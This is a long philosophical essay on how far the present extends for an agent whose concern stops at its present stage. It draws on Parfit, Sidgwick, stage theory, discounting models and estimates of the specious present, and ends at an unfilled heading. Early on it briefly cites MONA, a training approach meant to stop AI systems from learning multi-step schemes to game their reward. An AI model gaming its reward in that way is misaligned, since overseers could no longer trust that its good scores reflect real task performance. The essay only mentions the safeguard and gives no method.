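# How long the present lasts for an agent that cares only about its present stage

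## Concern that stops at the present, and what would fix where it stops

An agent has present-stage concern when the only things it cares about for their own sake happen within the present stage of its life. A stage is a temporal part of the agent, or a period in its life, and can be any length. Later events may still matter to the agent indirectly. For example, a future holiday may matter because looking forward to it is pleasant now, but the agent doesn't care about the holiday for its own sake. The boundary is the time at which the stage ends and concern stops.

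Philosophers have mostly used imagined agents that care only about their present stage to challenge the idea that a rational person looks after their own future. A practical counterpart in machine learning is the myopic agent, which ignores consequences beyond a short horizon. *MONA* (2025), a proposal for training AI systems by reward without teaching them long schemes for gaming that reward, describes an agent that considers only the reward for its next action and ignores the action's later consequences. In both fields, someone has to specify how long the present lasts. The main candidates are the instant, the span a subject seems to experience all at once, the time one deliberation or action takes, and an episode whose length someone sets from outside.

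### Stages, time-slices and segments

A time-slice is a stage with no duration, the agent at a single instant. A segment is longer than an instant and shorter than the whole life. Dietz (2018), in *Are My Temporal Parts Agents?*, uses the two words in much this way and gives "my October-part" as an example of a segment. Usage elsewhere is looser. *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) considers a "time-slice" theory on which each agent persists for a few seconds. On the stricter usage, those agents are short segments.

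The question of how far concern reaches arises for both perdurantists and endurantists, so asking it does not require taking a side in their dispute. Perdurantists hold that people extend through time as they extend through space, so someone who spends the morning at home and the afternoon in the library has one part in each place and is never wholly in either. Endurantists hold that the whole person is present at every moment, but they can read "my present stage" as a period of my life. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, adopts both readings, and Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, remarks that to speak of "me now" is not to discover a new kind of entity.

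Settling the metaphysics would not settle how long the present stage lasts, either. Dietz notes that perdurantists typically recognise a temporal part for every period of a person's existence. At noon, then, a person is in the middle of a present minute, a present hour and a present decade.

### Sidgwick's question and Parfit's charge

The classic challenge to prudence comes from the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) considers what sort of proof utilitarianism needs. People demand that the utilitarian explain why anyone should give up their own happiness for the greater happiness of somebody else, but they seldom demand that the egoist justify looking after one's own happiness over a whole life. Sidgwick thought the egoist should have to answer a question too: "Why should I sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future?"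 The question is hardest for followers of Hume, who take the self to be only a series of feelings. Sidgwick asked why, on that view, one part of the series should be concerned with another part any more than with some other series. He didn't pursue the question, on the ground that common sense sees no need to give people reasons for seeking their own interest.

He himself firmly believed in temporal neutrality, the view that the timing of a good or harm within a life does not in itself affect how much it matters. Brink points out that a neutral agent may still discount a distant good because it is less certain to arrive, or devote more to the prime of life because the same resources yield more happiness then. It may also put its good years last, if a life that improves is a better life as a whole.

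In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit turned Sidgwick's question into an objection to the structure of the self-interest theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. Parfit calls the theory "incompletely relative" because it is relative to persons but neutral between times, letting an agent single out himself but not the present. Its rivals treat persons and times alike, since impartial benevolence is neutral about both and a theory that ties reasons to the agent at the moment of acting is relative to both.

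The charge rests on an analogy between "I" and "now". Someone deciding what to do asks what *I* should do *now*, and "I" picks out a person in the way "now" picks out a time. Parfit grants that the analogy is only formal, since times do not resemble people. He builds three claims on it. The mildest is that a reason can hold for an agent at the time of acting without holding for the same agent at other times. A bolder claim is that all reasons must be relative to both the agent and the time. The third is that anyone who accepts a claim about reasons containing "I" must also accept the version that adds "now", so if the two conflict, the original must be rejected. Brink replies that a person who makes a sacrifice for their own future is compensated later, unlike someone who makes one for a stranger.

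Parfit does not advocate present-stage concern. On the hedonist's version of the self-interest theory, reason requires me to aim for my own greatest happiness. The corresponding view about the present is that reason requires me to aim now for my own greatest happiness now. Parfit calls this view the Egoism of the Present and finds it absurd. Suppose I am in agony that will end for ever if I bear it for one more minute. I can press a button that stops the agony at once, but it will return within a few minutes and last fifty years. The Egoism of the Present implies that I should press the button. Parfit takes this absurdity as a reason to give up the hedonist's original view as well, so the analogy counts against the self-interest theory without supporting living for the moment. A defender of prudence still has to explain why favouring one particular time is objectionable if favouring one particular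 person is not.

The button case also depends on how long the present lasts, which Parfit leaves open. If the agony returns after three minutes, an agent whose present lasts three seconds presses the button, but one whose present lasts ten minutes does not, because pressing would put seven minutes of pain within its present instead of one. If the agony returns after fifteen minutes, the second agent presses too. A reader commenting on *Incompletely Relative Rationality* (2005), a blog post restating Parfit's argument, similarly observed that the size of the time slice changes the logic, and that nothing seems to matter at all as the slice shrinks towards zero.

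### Two views that sound similar

Parfit's preferred alternative to self-interest, the present-aim theory, ties what I have most reason to do to my present desires, which he takes to include aims and projects. The name is misleading here because "present" refers to when I have the desire and doesn't limit when the desired thing happens. One of Parfit's examples is a person who chooses a painful death to save several strangers, giving up a good remaining life because of what he wants when he acts. Composers who want above all to produce a masterpiece have a present aim that may take decades to achieve. The version of the theory that Parfit defends can even require equal concern for every part of one's life, as long as it doesn't require this to be one's dominant concern.

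Present-stage concern restricts what an agent's desires are about. It describes an agent, whereas the present-aim theory is a claim about reasons, so the two can be combined. On the simplest version of the theory, which accepts desires without evaluating them, an agent whose present desires all concern the next ten minutes has most reason to serve those ten minutes. If it also had a strong desire about next year, what it had most reason to do would change.

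The Egoism of the Present comes closer, but it is a claim about what everyone has reason to do, and it concerns the agent's own well-being. An agent with present-stage concern need not be selfish. It might care intensely about a stranger's pain during the next ten minutes and not at all about the same pain in the eleventh minute.

The other related thesis is about how to evaluate rationality. Hedden (2015), in *Time-slice rationality*, argues that for this purpose the relation between two time-slices of one person is not importantly different from the relation between time-slices of different people. On this view, what attitudes you ought to have at a time does not directly depend on your attitudes at other times, and your beliefs about those other attitudes should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

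Hedden contrasts a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day, with no new evidence, and a conference hall full of physicists who disagree. The fickle physicist looks irrational, but the people in the hall do not. Hedden's explanation is that the people in the hall have different evidence, while the fickle physicist's stages all have the same evidence. This replaces the natural explanation, which is that people must stay consistent with their earlier selves. One motive for Hedden's view is imagined cases of duplication. If a machine destroys a traveller in New York and creates exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco, it seems possible to say what each copy ought to believe, given its evidence, without first deciding which copy, if either, is the traveller.

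None of this implies anything about what an agent should care about. The paper is about belief, and according to the paper, the view does not require temporal parts in the perdurantist's sense. Someone could accept the view and still devote their life to the welfare of people born a thousand years from now. Even if the view were extended to preferences and treated my later self the same as a stranger, I could still care about both.

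### The offers at noon

A single example brings out how much the length matters. At noon an agent can pay a small cost, which it feels at once, for a larger gain that is certain to come later. There are four such offers, with the gain arriving after one second, five minutes, eight hours or one year. The agent gets no pleasure from looking forward to the gain, so a gain beyond the boundary has nothing to recommend it. Write *c* for the cost, *g* for the gain, and *w* for the weight that the agent gives to the time when the gain arrives. The agent pays when *w* × *g* is greater than *c*. A temporally neutral agent sets *w* at 1 for all times and takes all four offers. With present-stage concern, *w* is 1 inside the stage and 0 outside it. If the stage begins at noon, the results are these:

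| Length of the present | Gain in one second | Gain in five minutes | Gain in eight hours | Gain in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Three seconds | accepts | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Ten minutes | accepts | accepts | refuses | refuses |
| A day | accepts | accepts | accepts | refuses |

An agent with a day-long present turns down a gain that would come in one year, however large, because it gives that gain no weight. This differs from ordinary impatience, which gives distant goods less weight but still some.

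The table shows what the agent chooses at noon. Its later choices depend on whether its present is a fixed block, which ends at a set time, or a rolling window, which always reaches the same distance ahead of now. Suppose someone repeats the five-minute offer at 12:06, so the gain would come at 12:11. If the present is a ten-minute block that began at noon, it ends at 12:10, and the agent refuses the offer it accepted six minutes before. If the present is a ten-minute rolling window, the agent accepts again, as it would at any time.

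Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, study both shapes in a formal model of agents that act in discrete steps. Their "constant horizon" is a rolling window in which an agent at step *k* gives weight 1 to a reward at step *t* if *t* − *k* is less than some number *H*, and weight 0 otherwise. Their "fixed lifetime" is a fixed block in which the agent gives weight 1 to every reward before some end point *m*, and weight 0 to the rest. They prove that an agent is certain to stick to its plans in every environment only if, at each step, its weights for the remaining steps are its original weights multiplied by a single constant. The fixed block meets this condition because the weights on the remaining steps never change. The rolling window doesn't, because it gives weight to rewards that previously had none. For example, a ten-minute window gives 12:15 a weight of 0 at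 noon but a weight of 1 at 12:06, and multiplying 0 by a constant can't produce 1.

The failure can lose the agent the entire reward. In one of their examples, an agent can collect a reward at any step, and the reward grows the longer the agent waits: 2/3 at the second step, 3/4 at the third, and so on towards 1. With a window of two steps, the agent waits at step one because the reward is larger at step two. At step two, its window includes step three, where the reward is larger still, so it waits again, and it goes on waiting forever. An agent with a fixed block would wait until the last step in the block and collect the reward then.

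This supports blocks only for an agent that has a single block and nothing after it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses a fixed lifetime for the sake of consistency, and its agent presumably has nothing left to do after the last step. People continue after a stage ends, and a succession of blocks is consistent within each block but not from one block to the next. If a day-long block ends at noon tomorrow and another begins, everything in the second day jumps from a weight of 0 to a weight of 1, and the new stage inherits whatever burdens the old one left it.

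The mathematics does not determine a length for either shape. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents a model of an ideal agent and describes the choice of horizon as its only significant arbitrary element. According to *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, fading the future out gradually does not avoid this choice, because the rate of fading sets an effective horizon.

### Four tests for a boundary

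So something else has to fix the boundary, and it is possible to say in advance what a good candidate would have to do.

A candidate should give one answer. An agent who knows only that the present lasts "a little while" can't tell whether to take the five-minute offer. A candidate can fail this test of determinacy by allowing several stopping points at once. Segments risk this, since Brink observes that any moment belongs to indefinitely many of them. A candidate can also fail by having a vague boundary, so that some times are neither clearly inside the stage nor clearly outside it. How much vagueness an agent can tolerate is a separate question. If the unclear times lie between nine and eleven minutes, the agent can still give a definite reply to all four offers at noon.

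The stage must also have capacity, meaning enough time for the agent to take in the offers, compare them, pay, and still exist when whatever it counts as a benefit arrives. The table relies on the assumption that an agent with a half-second present could consider four offers and reject them all, which may take more than half a second. A longer stage doesn't guarantee capacity, because a day-long block has the same problem in its last half-second.

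Relevance is harder to satisfy. A boundary is arbitrary unless something favours it over its rivals as the place for concern to stop. Midnight is determinate, and a stage that runs from one midnight to the next is long enough to act in, yet it is hard to see why a pain at one minute past should matter less than a pain at one minute to. Parfit imagines a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, only because the longer ordeal is more than a year away. Parfit is fairly tolerant of people whose concern fades as the future recedes, because their bias is at least proportional to what it responds to. A sharp line based purely on position seems to him a clear case of irrationality. Present-stage concern drops from full weight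 to none, a sharper line than this man's, so it needs a difference between the two sides even more.

The remaining test, independence, requires that something other than the agent's existing pattern of care determine where the present ends. Otherwise, there is no fact about the present for that care to follow. Defining an agent's present stage as the stretch of time it cares about would give a definite answer in many cases and obviously connect the boundary to concern, but it would make present-stage concern trivial. *Prudence and Perdurance* imagines Jeremy, who at thirteen does not care what happens to him in old age. If his concern stops at seventy, then by this definition his present lasts fifty-seven years, and he cares only about his present stage. The same would be true of a woman who plans carefully for her nineties, because her present would extend into her nineties.

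## The instant as the present

Unlike any longer stage, an instant doesn't require anyone to choose its length. Someone who proposes a present of three seconds must explain why it isn't two or four. Concern that depends on time at all also seems to end up confined to the instant. An agent with a ten-minute present is still neutral among the times within it, so it will accept a pain in the first minute to avoid a worse one in the ninth, which is prudence on a small scale. If it matters so much that the eleventh minute is not now, it's hard to see why it doesn't matter that the ninth isn't either. An instant avoids this problem because it contains no separate times to be neutral among. Critics of present-stage concern use this argument as one half of a dilemma about where to stop.

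This has some support in metaphysics. In *How Things Persist*, Hawley argues that the shortest stages of things must be as brief as any possible change. Nothing can be both green and yellow all over, so a ripening banana must have one stage that is green and another that is yellow. A stage that changed colour would raise the same problem. Even a thing that keeps its colour can move, and Hawley concludes that the shortest stages have no duration.

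According to *Prudence and Perdurance*, it is hard to see what reasons a whole person could have for acting, since a person wants one thing at one time and the opposite at another. The same problem arises for a stage that lasts an afternoon, or even a second, if the person changes their mind during it. It never arises for an instantaneous stage, which is too short to include a change of mind.

### Whether a time-slice can be an agent

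The main objection to the instant is that a time-slice is too short to be an agent. The argument has four premises:

1. An agent must be able to deliberate and act.
2. Deliberating takes time, and so does acting.
3. Whatever deliberates or acts must exist for as long as the deliberation or action lasts.
4. A time-slice has no duration.

If all four are true, no time-slice is an agent, and an agent whose whole existence is its present instant is impossible.

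The first premise is too strong if it applies to everything that cares, since a dog can presumably care about its dinner without deliberating. But it is reasonable for an agent that has to compare the offers at noon.

*Prudence and Perdurance* relies on the second premise when it rules out slices as too thin to deliberate or act. The claim about deliberation seems true only of creatures with slow brains. In *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, Ferrero (2022) borrows the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea of a "frictionless deliberator", which works through any problem and chooses at a single moment, without using any resources. It is harder to fit an action into an instant. Ferrero (2022) observes in *Agency and time* that even the shortest imaginable action produces or prevents some change from one moment to the next. If time is dense, so that there is always another instant between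 any two, there is no next moment, and the change needs an interval. Ferrero also describes "pure momentary agents", which exist only for a moment and care only about what happens in it. Their concern for the present stage is about as extreme as any in the literature on agency, yet Ferrero makes the moment long enough for one basic action and adds that these agents are not instantaneous.

The third premise remains. Dietz says that if an agent has to exist throughout at least one process of reflection or deliberation, then time-slices are too short-lived to count as agents. A defender of the instant can deny that an agent has to exist that long.

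### Borrowing from neighbouring times

The best-developed way of denying it comes from stage theory, the view that people are instantaneous stages. Sider (1996) holds in *All the World's a Stage* that a stage can believe that snow is white even if its having that belief depends on what other stages are like. Similarly, a person can be surrounded because of where other people are standing, and it is still that person who is surrounded. Hawley extends the idea to "lingering predicates", such as "is thinking of Vienna", which seem to take time to satisfy. A stage is thinking of Vienna if it has the right neighbours, much as a piece of wood is a table leg partly because of how it relates to other pieces of wood. Brink had argued that slices are too short to have interests or perform actions. Hawley replies that this argument works only if having interests and acting are intrinsic, meaning that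 they depend on nothing outside the slice.

Dietz imagines a being that comes into existence as an exact match for some five-year stage of your adult life, lives through five matching years, and is then annihilated. It would clearly be an agent, so if agency is intrinsic, your five-year stage is an agent as well. A duplicate of an instantaneous slice, by contrast, would exist only for an instant. Sider allows that such an isolated stage would have no beliefs, and Hawley agrees that it couldn't be thinking of Vienna. A slice can therefore be an agent only if agency is not intrinsic. It is unclear how many other stages it would need around it. Hawley asks how many stages must come together before each can count as a banana, and admits to having no answer except that two would presumably be too few.

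I think the reply succeeds for believing and wanting but is less convincing for deliberating. A distinction of Ferrero's helps explain why. Anyone who is walking has already walked, but someone who is building a house may never have built one. Deliberating is like building, since its point is to reach a verdict. Neighbouring stages can make it true that a slice *is deliberating*, but the slice doesn't carry out a whole deliberation, because the slice that reaches the verdict depends on the work of earlier slices.

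Those earlier slices also had no motive to deliberate. If the slice at two seconds to noon cares only about its own instant, it gains nothing from preparing a choice that another slice will make. The lack of motive may not prevent deliberation, because an activity can continue without anyone aiming at the whole of it. In one of Ferrero's examples, a pigeon is concerned only with the seeds in front of it, but its pecks add up to a long and useful bout of foraging. Deliberation might continue in the same way, out of habit. But the slices would then depend on a mechanism that their own concern does nothing to maintain.

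### Whether the concern stays inside the instant

Even if a slice's wants can depend on what happens at other times, that alone doesn't make it care about those times, because a want can depend on one time and be about another. A slice at noon might want the present instant to be pleasant, and have that want only because of what happened a minute earlier, without caring about that earlier minute.

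But the same device gives the slice a future. On Sider's account, an instantaneous stage can truthfully say "I was once a boy" because some earlier stage was a boy and stands to the present one in whatever relation links the stages of a single person. Likewise, "I will be in pain at five past twelve" is true of the slice at noon because a suitably related later stage is in pain. Sider also argues that what happens to a future person matters to me if and only if I *will be* that person. Hawley thinks that borrowed goals may even strengthen the case for special concern about oneself, at least in the near future, because what my past and future selves are like partly determines my present goals.

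An agent with present-stage concern can still agree that it will be in pain at five past twelve and not care, because the pain isn't happening now. But it can no longer say that the pain will happen to somebody else. This removes one tempting reason for limiting the present to an instant, which is that the slice is a separate individual that gets nothing back for a sacrifice. Hawley distinguishes two principles about compensation. On one, a sacrifice is unreasonable unless the same *person* benefits, and on the other it is unreasonable unless the very same *stage* does. The argument for the instant requires the second principle, and Hawley finds only the first at all plausible.

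Some philosophers doubt that a stage theorist can hold both that a person is an instantaneous stage and that the person persists. Hansson Wahlberg argues in *Can I be an Instantaneous Stage and yet Persist Through Time?* that if a persisting thing is identical to a stage, whatever is true of one must be true of the other. The theorist must then either give up the identity or say that stages are both instantaneous and persisting, which requires more than one sense of "persist". Sider had already accepted something like the second option. On his view, a stage doesn't exist tomorrow *as a stage*, but it does *as a person*. If that is right, the question of how long the agent at noon lasts has two answers, and the claim that concern should follow the shorter one needs a further argument.

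### Adding up welfare over an instant

Even if an instantaneous slice could choose, all its options would be equally good for it. The blog reader who suspected that nothing matters as the time slice shrinks towards zero was right, at least for an agent that adds up welfare over time.

Let *u* be the rate at which welfare accrues, in units per second, and let *d* be the length of the present stage in seconds. If the rate is steady, the stage contains *u* × *d* units. If ecstasy has a rate of 10, a stage of one second contains 10 units, a stage of a thousandth of a second contains 0.01, and an instant contains none. An instant of agony at a rate of −10 also contains none. An agent that sums the welfare in its present instant is therefore indifferent between ecstasy and agony.

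Unlike the agent with a half-second present, the instantaneous agent has no reason to refuse the four offers at noon, since a burden felt for no time also amounts to nothing. It doesn't care whether it presses Parfit's button, either. The only exceptions would be goods that occur entirely at an instant, as winning a race perhaps does, but pleasure and pain don't occur that way.

An obvious repair is to use the average instead of the total. Dividing *u* × *d* by *d* gives *u*, however small *d* is, so the agent can rank instants by their rate of welfare and prefer ecstasy to agony. Unfortunately, this doesn't let the agent rank acts. When the agent chooses at noon, pressing the button can stop the agony only afterwards, so it can't change the rate at noon. That rate is the same for every option, and the agent is again indifferent among them.

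There are two possible ways around this, but neither helps much. First, the act of choosing might itself be pleasant. A frictionless deliberator that cared only about the instant of choice would then pick whichever choice felt best to make, regardless of what it led to. Second, one could consider shorter and shorter stages without ever reaching zero, as economists do when they model a vanishing present. Suppose that pressing the button takes the rate from −10 to 0 at every time after noon. Then over any stage that starts at noon, however short, the average is 0 if the agent presses and −10 if it doesn't, so the limit favours pressing. But this requires the act to take effect with no delay. If the relief takes a tenth of a second to arrive, every stage shorter than that has an average of −10 either way, and the preference disappears.

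### Agents that live in steps

This arithmetic does not apply to an agent whose time comes in steps, as it does in Lattimore and Hutter's model. Reward there comes as an amount per step, not at a rate, so even the shortest possible stage, one step, can contain reward. If the reward for an act falls in the same step as the act, the agent can also affect that reward, which is all it cares about. With a one-step window, their agent that waited forever for a growing reward would take whatever was available at the first step.

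However, the step is the shortest unit of time only within the model. In the world, it covers a stretch of time whose length the agent's designer chooses. Suppose two heating controllers care only about the current step, but one takes a step every second and the other every ten minutes. A gain five minutes away can fall within the second controller's present but not the first's, and the idea of a step gives no reason to prefer either design.

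If time were discrete, it would consist of smallest units, each with a unique successor, and one such unit would be a natural length for the present. Hawley takes the success of physics, which treats time as a continuous variable, as evidence that time is not discrete. Even a natural unit would solve only part of the problem. An agent's welfare over one unit need not be zero, but if an act in one unit makes a difference only in the next, the agent still cannot affect its welfare in the current unit.

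### How the instant does on the four tests

The instant does best on independence, because noon is an instant whatever anyone happens to care about.

An instantaneous present also has a perfectly determinate length, but it is less clear which instant is the present, because asking "what should I do now?" takes a second or so. Hawley notices the same problem with "the banana is now yellow", which nobody can utter at a single instant. The sentence might require the banana to be yellow at some instant around the time of speaking, or at all of them, or it might be vague which instant counts. For an agent that adds up or averages welfare, the choice of instant hardly matters in practice, because at every instant the agent is indifferent between accepting and refusing every offer. The controversial view that time is "gunky", which Dietz mentions, raises a more basic worry. On that view, every stretch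 of time divides into shorter stretches and there are no instants, so there would be no instantaneous stage.

Whether the instant is a relevant boundary depends on which differences count as relevant. A pain at noon and a pain a thousandth of a second later are normally parts of one pain, and it is doubtful that anyone could feel a pain that lasted no time. The two parts differ only in that one is present and the other is not. If that difference is enough, no boundary is better than the instant, but if the boundary must mark a difference in what the agent experiences, the present stage has to be longer.

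The instant is too short to be the present for such an agent, because a slice that brief lacks the capacity to bring about anything while it still exists, apart from any pleasure in the choosing itself. Stage theory may let the slice want things and be in the middle of doing them, but the results come after it is gone.

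## The span of felt experience as the present

Anyone who watches a shooting star seems to see it moving. The whole streak seems present at once, so they don't infer the motion from a memory of where the star was. The stretch of time that a subject seems to experience all at once is called the specious present. It is a natural limit for the concern of an agent that cares only about its present stage, and it can contain a pain or a pleasure.

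William James made the term "specious present" famous in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), crediting it to E. R. Clay. Clay's examples were a meteor and a bar of a song, whose notes all seem present to the listener. He called this present "specious" because he thought the notes really belong to the recent past and the true present is only the point where past and future meet. James was less troubled by the illusion, and wrote that the present we actually deal with is "no knife-edge, but a saddle-back", wide enough to sit on and look both ways.

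### How long an experience of change lasts

Music takes time, but that doesn't settle how much time the experience of hearing it takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) groups answers to this question into three models.

On the cinematic model, experiences are like the stills in a film. They have hardly any duration and contain no motion, so there is no specious present. On the retentional model, each experience is also momentary, or nearly so, but its content covers an interval. When someone hears the second of two notes, their experience at that moment presents both the note now sounding and the one just gone. On the extensional model, an experience lasts as long as what it presents. If one note takes a second to give way to the next, the experience of hearing this also takes a second.

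The models matter for an agent that cares only about its present experience. On the extensional model, that experience might last a second. On the retentional model, it happens more or less at an instant, and only its content is a second long. If the present stage is the time at which the experience happens, then on the retentional model the agent's present is again only an instant, and it has no time to bring anything about.

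Two principles support different models of temporal experience. The first is that presenting something takes exactly as long as the thing presented, so when a traffic light changes, we see the red before we see the green. This favours the extensional model. The second, which favours the retentional model, is that we can be aware of a succession only if we are aware of it at a single moment. The second principle sounds less plausible, but it responds to a real puzzle, which is that someone can hear the note C and then the note D without hearing D follow C. Retentionalists explain the difference by putting both notes into one momentary experience.

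Arstila (2023), in *Explanation in theories of the specious present*, argues that neither model has explained how we experience change. On some newer snapshot theories, hearing "do" unconsciously affects how we then hear "re", so we hear one follow the other even though no single experience contains both. If such a theory is correct, we perceive change without having a specious present. The dispute is still open. *No Mere Illusion* (2025) defends the retentional view, while the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch describe consciousness as a series of separate snapshots, each covering about a tenth of a second.

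### A present that has mostly happened

If the specious present contains only what has just happened, as Clay defined it, the agent with four offers at noon cannot change anything it cares about. It is then indifferent among its options, as the instantaneous agent was. James also placed the core of the specious present in the seconds that "have just elapsed", with a vague fringe on either side. The forward fringe is a foretaste of what is about to happen, so it can include the anticipation of relief but not the relief itself.

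The extensional model does better because an experience that begins at noon and lasts a second is still going on half a second later, when an act at noon could already have made a difference to it. A retentionalist could also let the present stage begin at noon and last as long as a specious present. But that would use only the length of the specious present, since at noon the agent is not yet experiencing what comes next.

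The length of the span also depends on whether it is measured by the clock or by how long it feels. *The Specious Present*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes felt seconds as "seconds*" to distinguish them from clock seconds. The two measures usually agree, but a one-millisecond flash of light can produce a visual experience that lasts 100 to 400 times as long, and a minute spent waiting for a pan to boil can contain more than sixty seconds*. If a dull minute feels like ninety seconds, a present of three felt seconds lasts two seconds by the clock.

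The span may also change. The philosopher Michael Lockwood suggested that the world seems to slow down in an emergency because the specious present shrinks, so fewer changes fit into it. Ian Phillips, another philosopher, proposed instead that the person's thoughts speed up. If Lockwood is right, and the agent's concern extends only as far as the specious present, measured in clock time, a driver would care about less of the future when the car starts to skid.

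### Estimates from a third of a second to twelve seconds

The longest of the main estimates of the specious present is forty times the shortest. Most of them appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosophers Galen Strawson, Barry Dainton and Lockwood proposed their own figures, while the psychologists Vittorio Benussi, Ernst Pöppel and Paul Fraisse, like James, drew on experiments.

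| Proposed by | Length in seconds | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Strawson | About 0.3 | A philosopher's estimate |
| Dainton | 0.5 or less | A tentative philosopher's estimate |
| Benussi | 0.75 | Experiments on the longest change that people experience as a whole |
| Lockwood | 1 to 1.5 | A philosopher's estimate, offered as more realistic than Dainton's |
| Pöppel | 2 to 3 | Experiments on timing, rhythm and ambiguous figures |
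| Fraisse | Up to 5 | A review of how people perceive durations before they have to rely on memory |
| James | About 12 | The longest series of sounds that listeners could recognise as a whole |

James's figure of twelve seconds is the easiest to challenge. A student of the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt had found that listeners could identify a series of forty strokes without error if they grouped the strokes in fives or eights. The best spacing was between 0.18 and 0.3 seconds. James multiplied forty by 0.3, but at the closer spacing the same strokes take only 7.2 seconds. When listeners grouped the strokes only in pairs, they managed sixteen, which take less than five seconds even at the wider spacing. In any case, recognising a series you have heard before depends on memory, so it does not show that the first stroke still seems present when the last one sounds.

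Benussi tried to measure the longest interval that people can experience as a whole. However, the philosopher J. D. Mabbott thought that the popular figure of 0.75 seconds came largely from experiments by Wundt's followers in the 1880s, which tested what length of interval people judge most accurately. Five of the seven results that James lists from such experiments do fall between 0.71 and 0.75 seconds. But the interval that people judge most accurately need not be the longest one they can experience as a whole, and Mabbott adds that later attempts to repeat the findings failed.

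### The evidence for three seconds

Pöppel's range has had the most influence on recent psychology. *The Role of Event Number and Duration in Time-Compressed Memory Replay*, a recent study of how people replay events in memory, starts from a subjective present of about three seconds and uses video clips in multiples of that length.

Pöppel argued that several unrelated experiments point to the same span of about two to three seconds. People can accurately reproduce the length of a sound or a light up to two or three seconds, but do worse with longer ones. Listeners spontaneously group identical clicks into a rhythm, and the groups last up to about 2.5 seconds. When people look at a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, what they see switches about every three seconds.

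The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that none of this directly concerns the experience of change, and offers a test in which you clap three times, one second apart, and ask yourself whether you are still directly aware of the first clap when you hear the third. Most people would presumably say no, which suggests that the specious present is shorter than two seconds.

White (2017), in *The three-second "subjective present"*, reviewed the experiments and found that they do not agree on three seconds. In the studies of reproduced durations that Pöppel cited, errors grew steadily with length, with no clear break at three seconds. White did find some evidence for a break in an experiment from 1930, where the variability of people's reproductions stayed at around 8 to 10 per cent for durations up to two seconds, then jumped to about 16 per cent. Pöppel's theory also says that the brain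 binds events together automatically within the three-second window. But in several later studies, a distracting second task disrupted people's timing on both sides of the supposed boundary, which is hard to reconcile with an automatic process.

Experiments on rhythm produced a different estimate. At one beat per second, listeners grouped the beats into units lasting two to three seconds, but at five beats per second the units lasted only about one second. When the beats were more than about 1.5 seconds apart, most listeners stopped hearing a rhythm. The Necker cube, a line drawing, seems to flip between two orientations about every five seconds on average. Experimenters could vary that average from 1.6 seconds to more than 12 by changing how long the drawing disappeared between flashes.

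Researchers had also looked for a three-second unit in everyday behaviour. One team found that people chew for an average of 2.9 seconds before pausing, while another found an average of 13 seconds. White attributes the difference to how the teams defined a pause, with the first requiring at least 1.5 seconds and the second at least 2 seconds. The length of a natural unit of action should not depend so heavily on a half-second change in definition.

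The best evidence for three seconds comes from an experiment with scrambled film clips. The researchers shuffled each clip within windows of different lengths and asked viewers how hard it was to follow. Difficulty rose sharply when the window grew from 1.6 to 3.2 seconds, which is what we would expect if the brain can put events back in order only within a window of about that length. White considers this suggestive and the right kind of research, but wants to see it repeated with other senses and other materials.

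White proposes that the brain integrates information over many windows at once, from thousandths of a second for feeling the texture of a cloth to perhaps minutes for following a story. Each window is limited by the amount of information it can hold rather than by a fixed duration. When listeners heard a story at a faster speed, their brains' windows for speech shortened to match, though this adjustment began to fail at double speed. If an agent's concern covered only such a window, its present would be shorter when it listened to a fast talker than when it listened to a slow one.

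White's later paper *The perceived present* (2020) gives the name to something much briefer, a body of information that the brain has labelled "present". The brain holds each item for at most about 100 milliseconds before losing it or passing it on to memory. Since even the fastest visual perceptions take about 130 milliseconds to form, everything with the label is already out of date. The label and its function define this structure, so researchers can study it without settling whether the information is conscious. It is therefore a different thing from the specious present, and its length can't serve as an eighth estimate in the table.

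### Experiencing things together

Even if the specious present had an agreed length, James's description suggests that it would not divide a life into short blocks, each with its own concerns. He wrote that if one thought takes in A to G, the next takes in B to H, and the one after that C to I. Specious presents that overlap like this form a rolling window, and concern that follows them has the inconsistency that Lattimore and Hutter found in rolling windows generally.

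Overlap causes more trouble on the extensional model. If each experience lasts one second and a new one begins at every moment, then just after noon the agent is having one experience that began half a second before noon and another that began at noon. A gain that arrives 0.8 seconds after noon falls within the second experience but not the first. The question of whether the gain is part of "my present experience" therefore has no single answer, as with longer segments that overlap. The retentional model avoids this problem because each moment has only one spread of content.

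Not everyone thinks these spans of experience overlap. Pöppel writes as if consciousness comes in separate segments of a few seconds, and Tononi and Koch's snapshots don't overlap either. On these views, a life would divide into blocks.

It is harder to say whether experiencing things together gives anyone a reason to care only about them. One reason to think it does is that I feel a pain within my specious present directly, whereas I have to imagine or predict a pain ten seconds away. If pain is bad because of how it feels to the subject, the subject might seem to have a special reason to care about the pains they are feeling now.

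But the pain ten seconds away will be just as real to me when it comes. It is bad because of how it will feel then, and whether I experience it together with my present pain makes no obvious difference. Suppose a headache and a toothache will each last a second. I will experience them together if they come at the same time, but not if they come a minute apart. It would be strange if that gap took away my reason to avoid the second pain.

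Defenders of the specious present often compare it to the visual field, since both let a subject take in several things at once. The comparison doesn't support limiting concern to the specious present. The edge of the visual field is a real feature of experience, but nobody concludes that only the things in view matter. People also don't notice an edge in time. If specious presents overlap, a six-second cramp feels continuous, and nothing in the experience marks the point at which an agent with a three-second present would stop caring about it.

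The candidate also gives no length for the present of an agent that has no experiences. A simple heating controller has no specious present, and neither does a person in dreamless sleep. White's perceived present could be extended to a machine that labels its sensor readings "present" for a tenth of a second, whether or not it feels anything, but the machine's designer would then choose the length, and the label would show only which readings were the latest.

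### Strawson's short-lived selves

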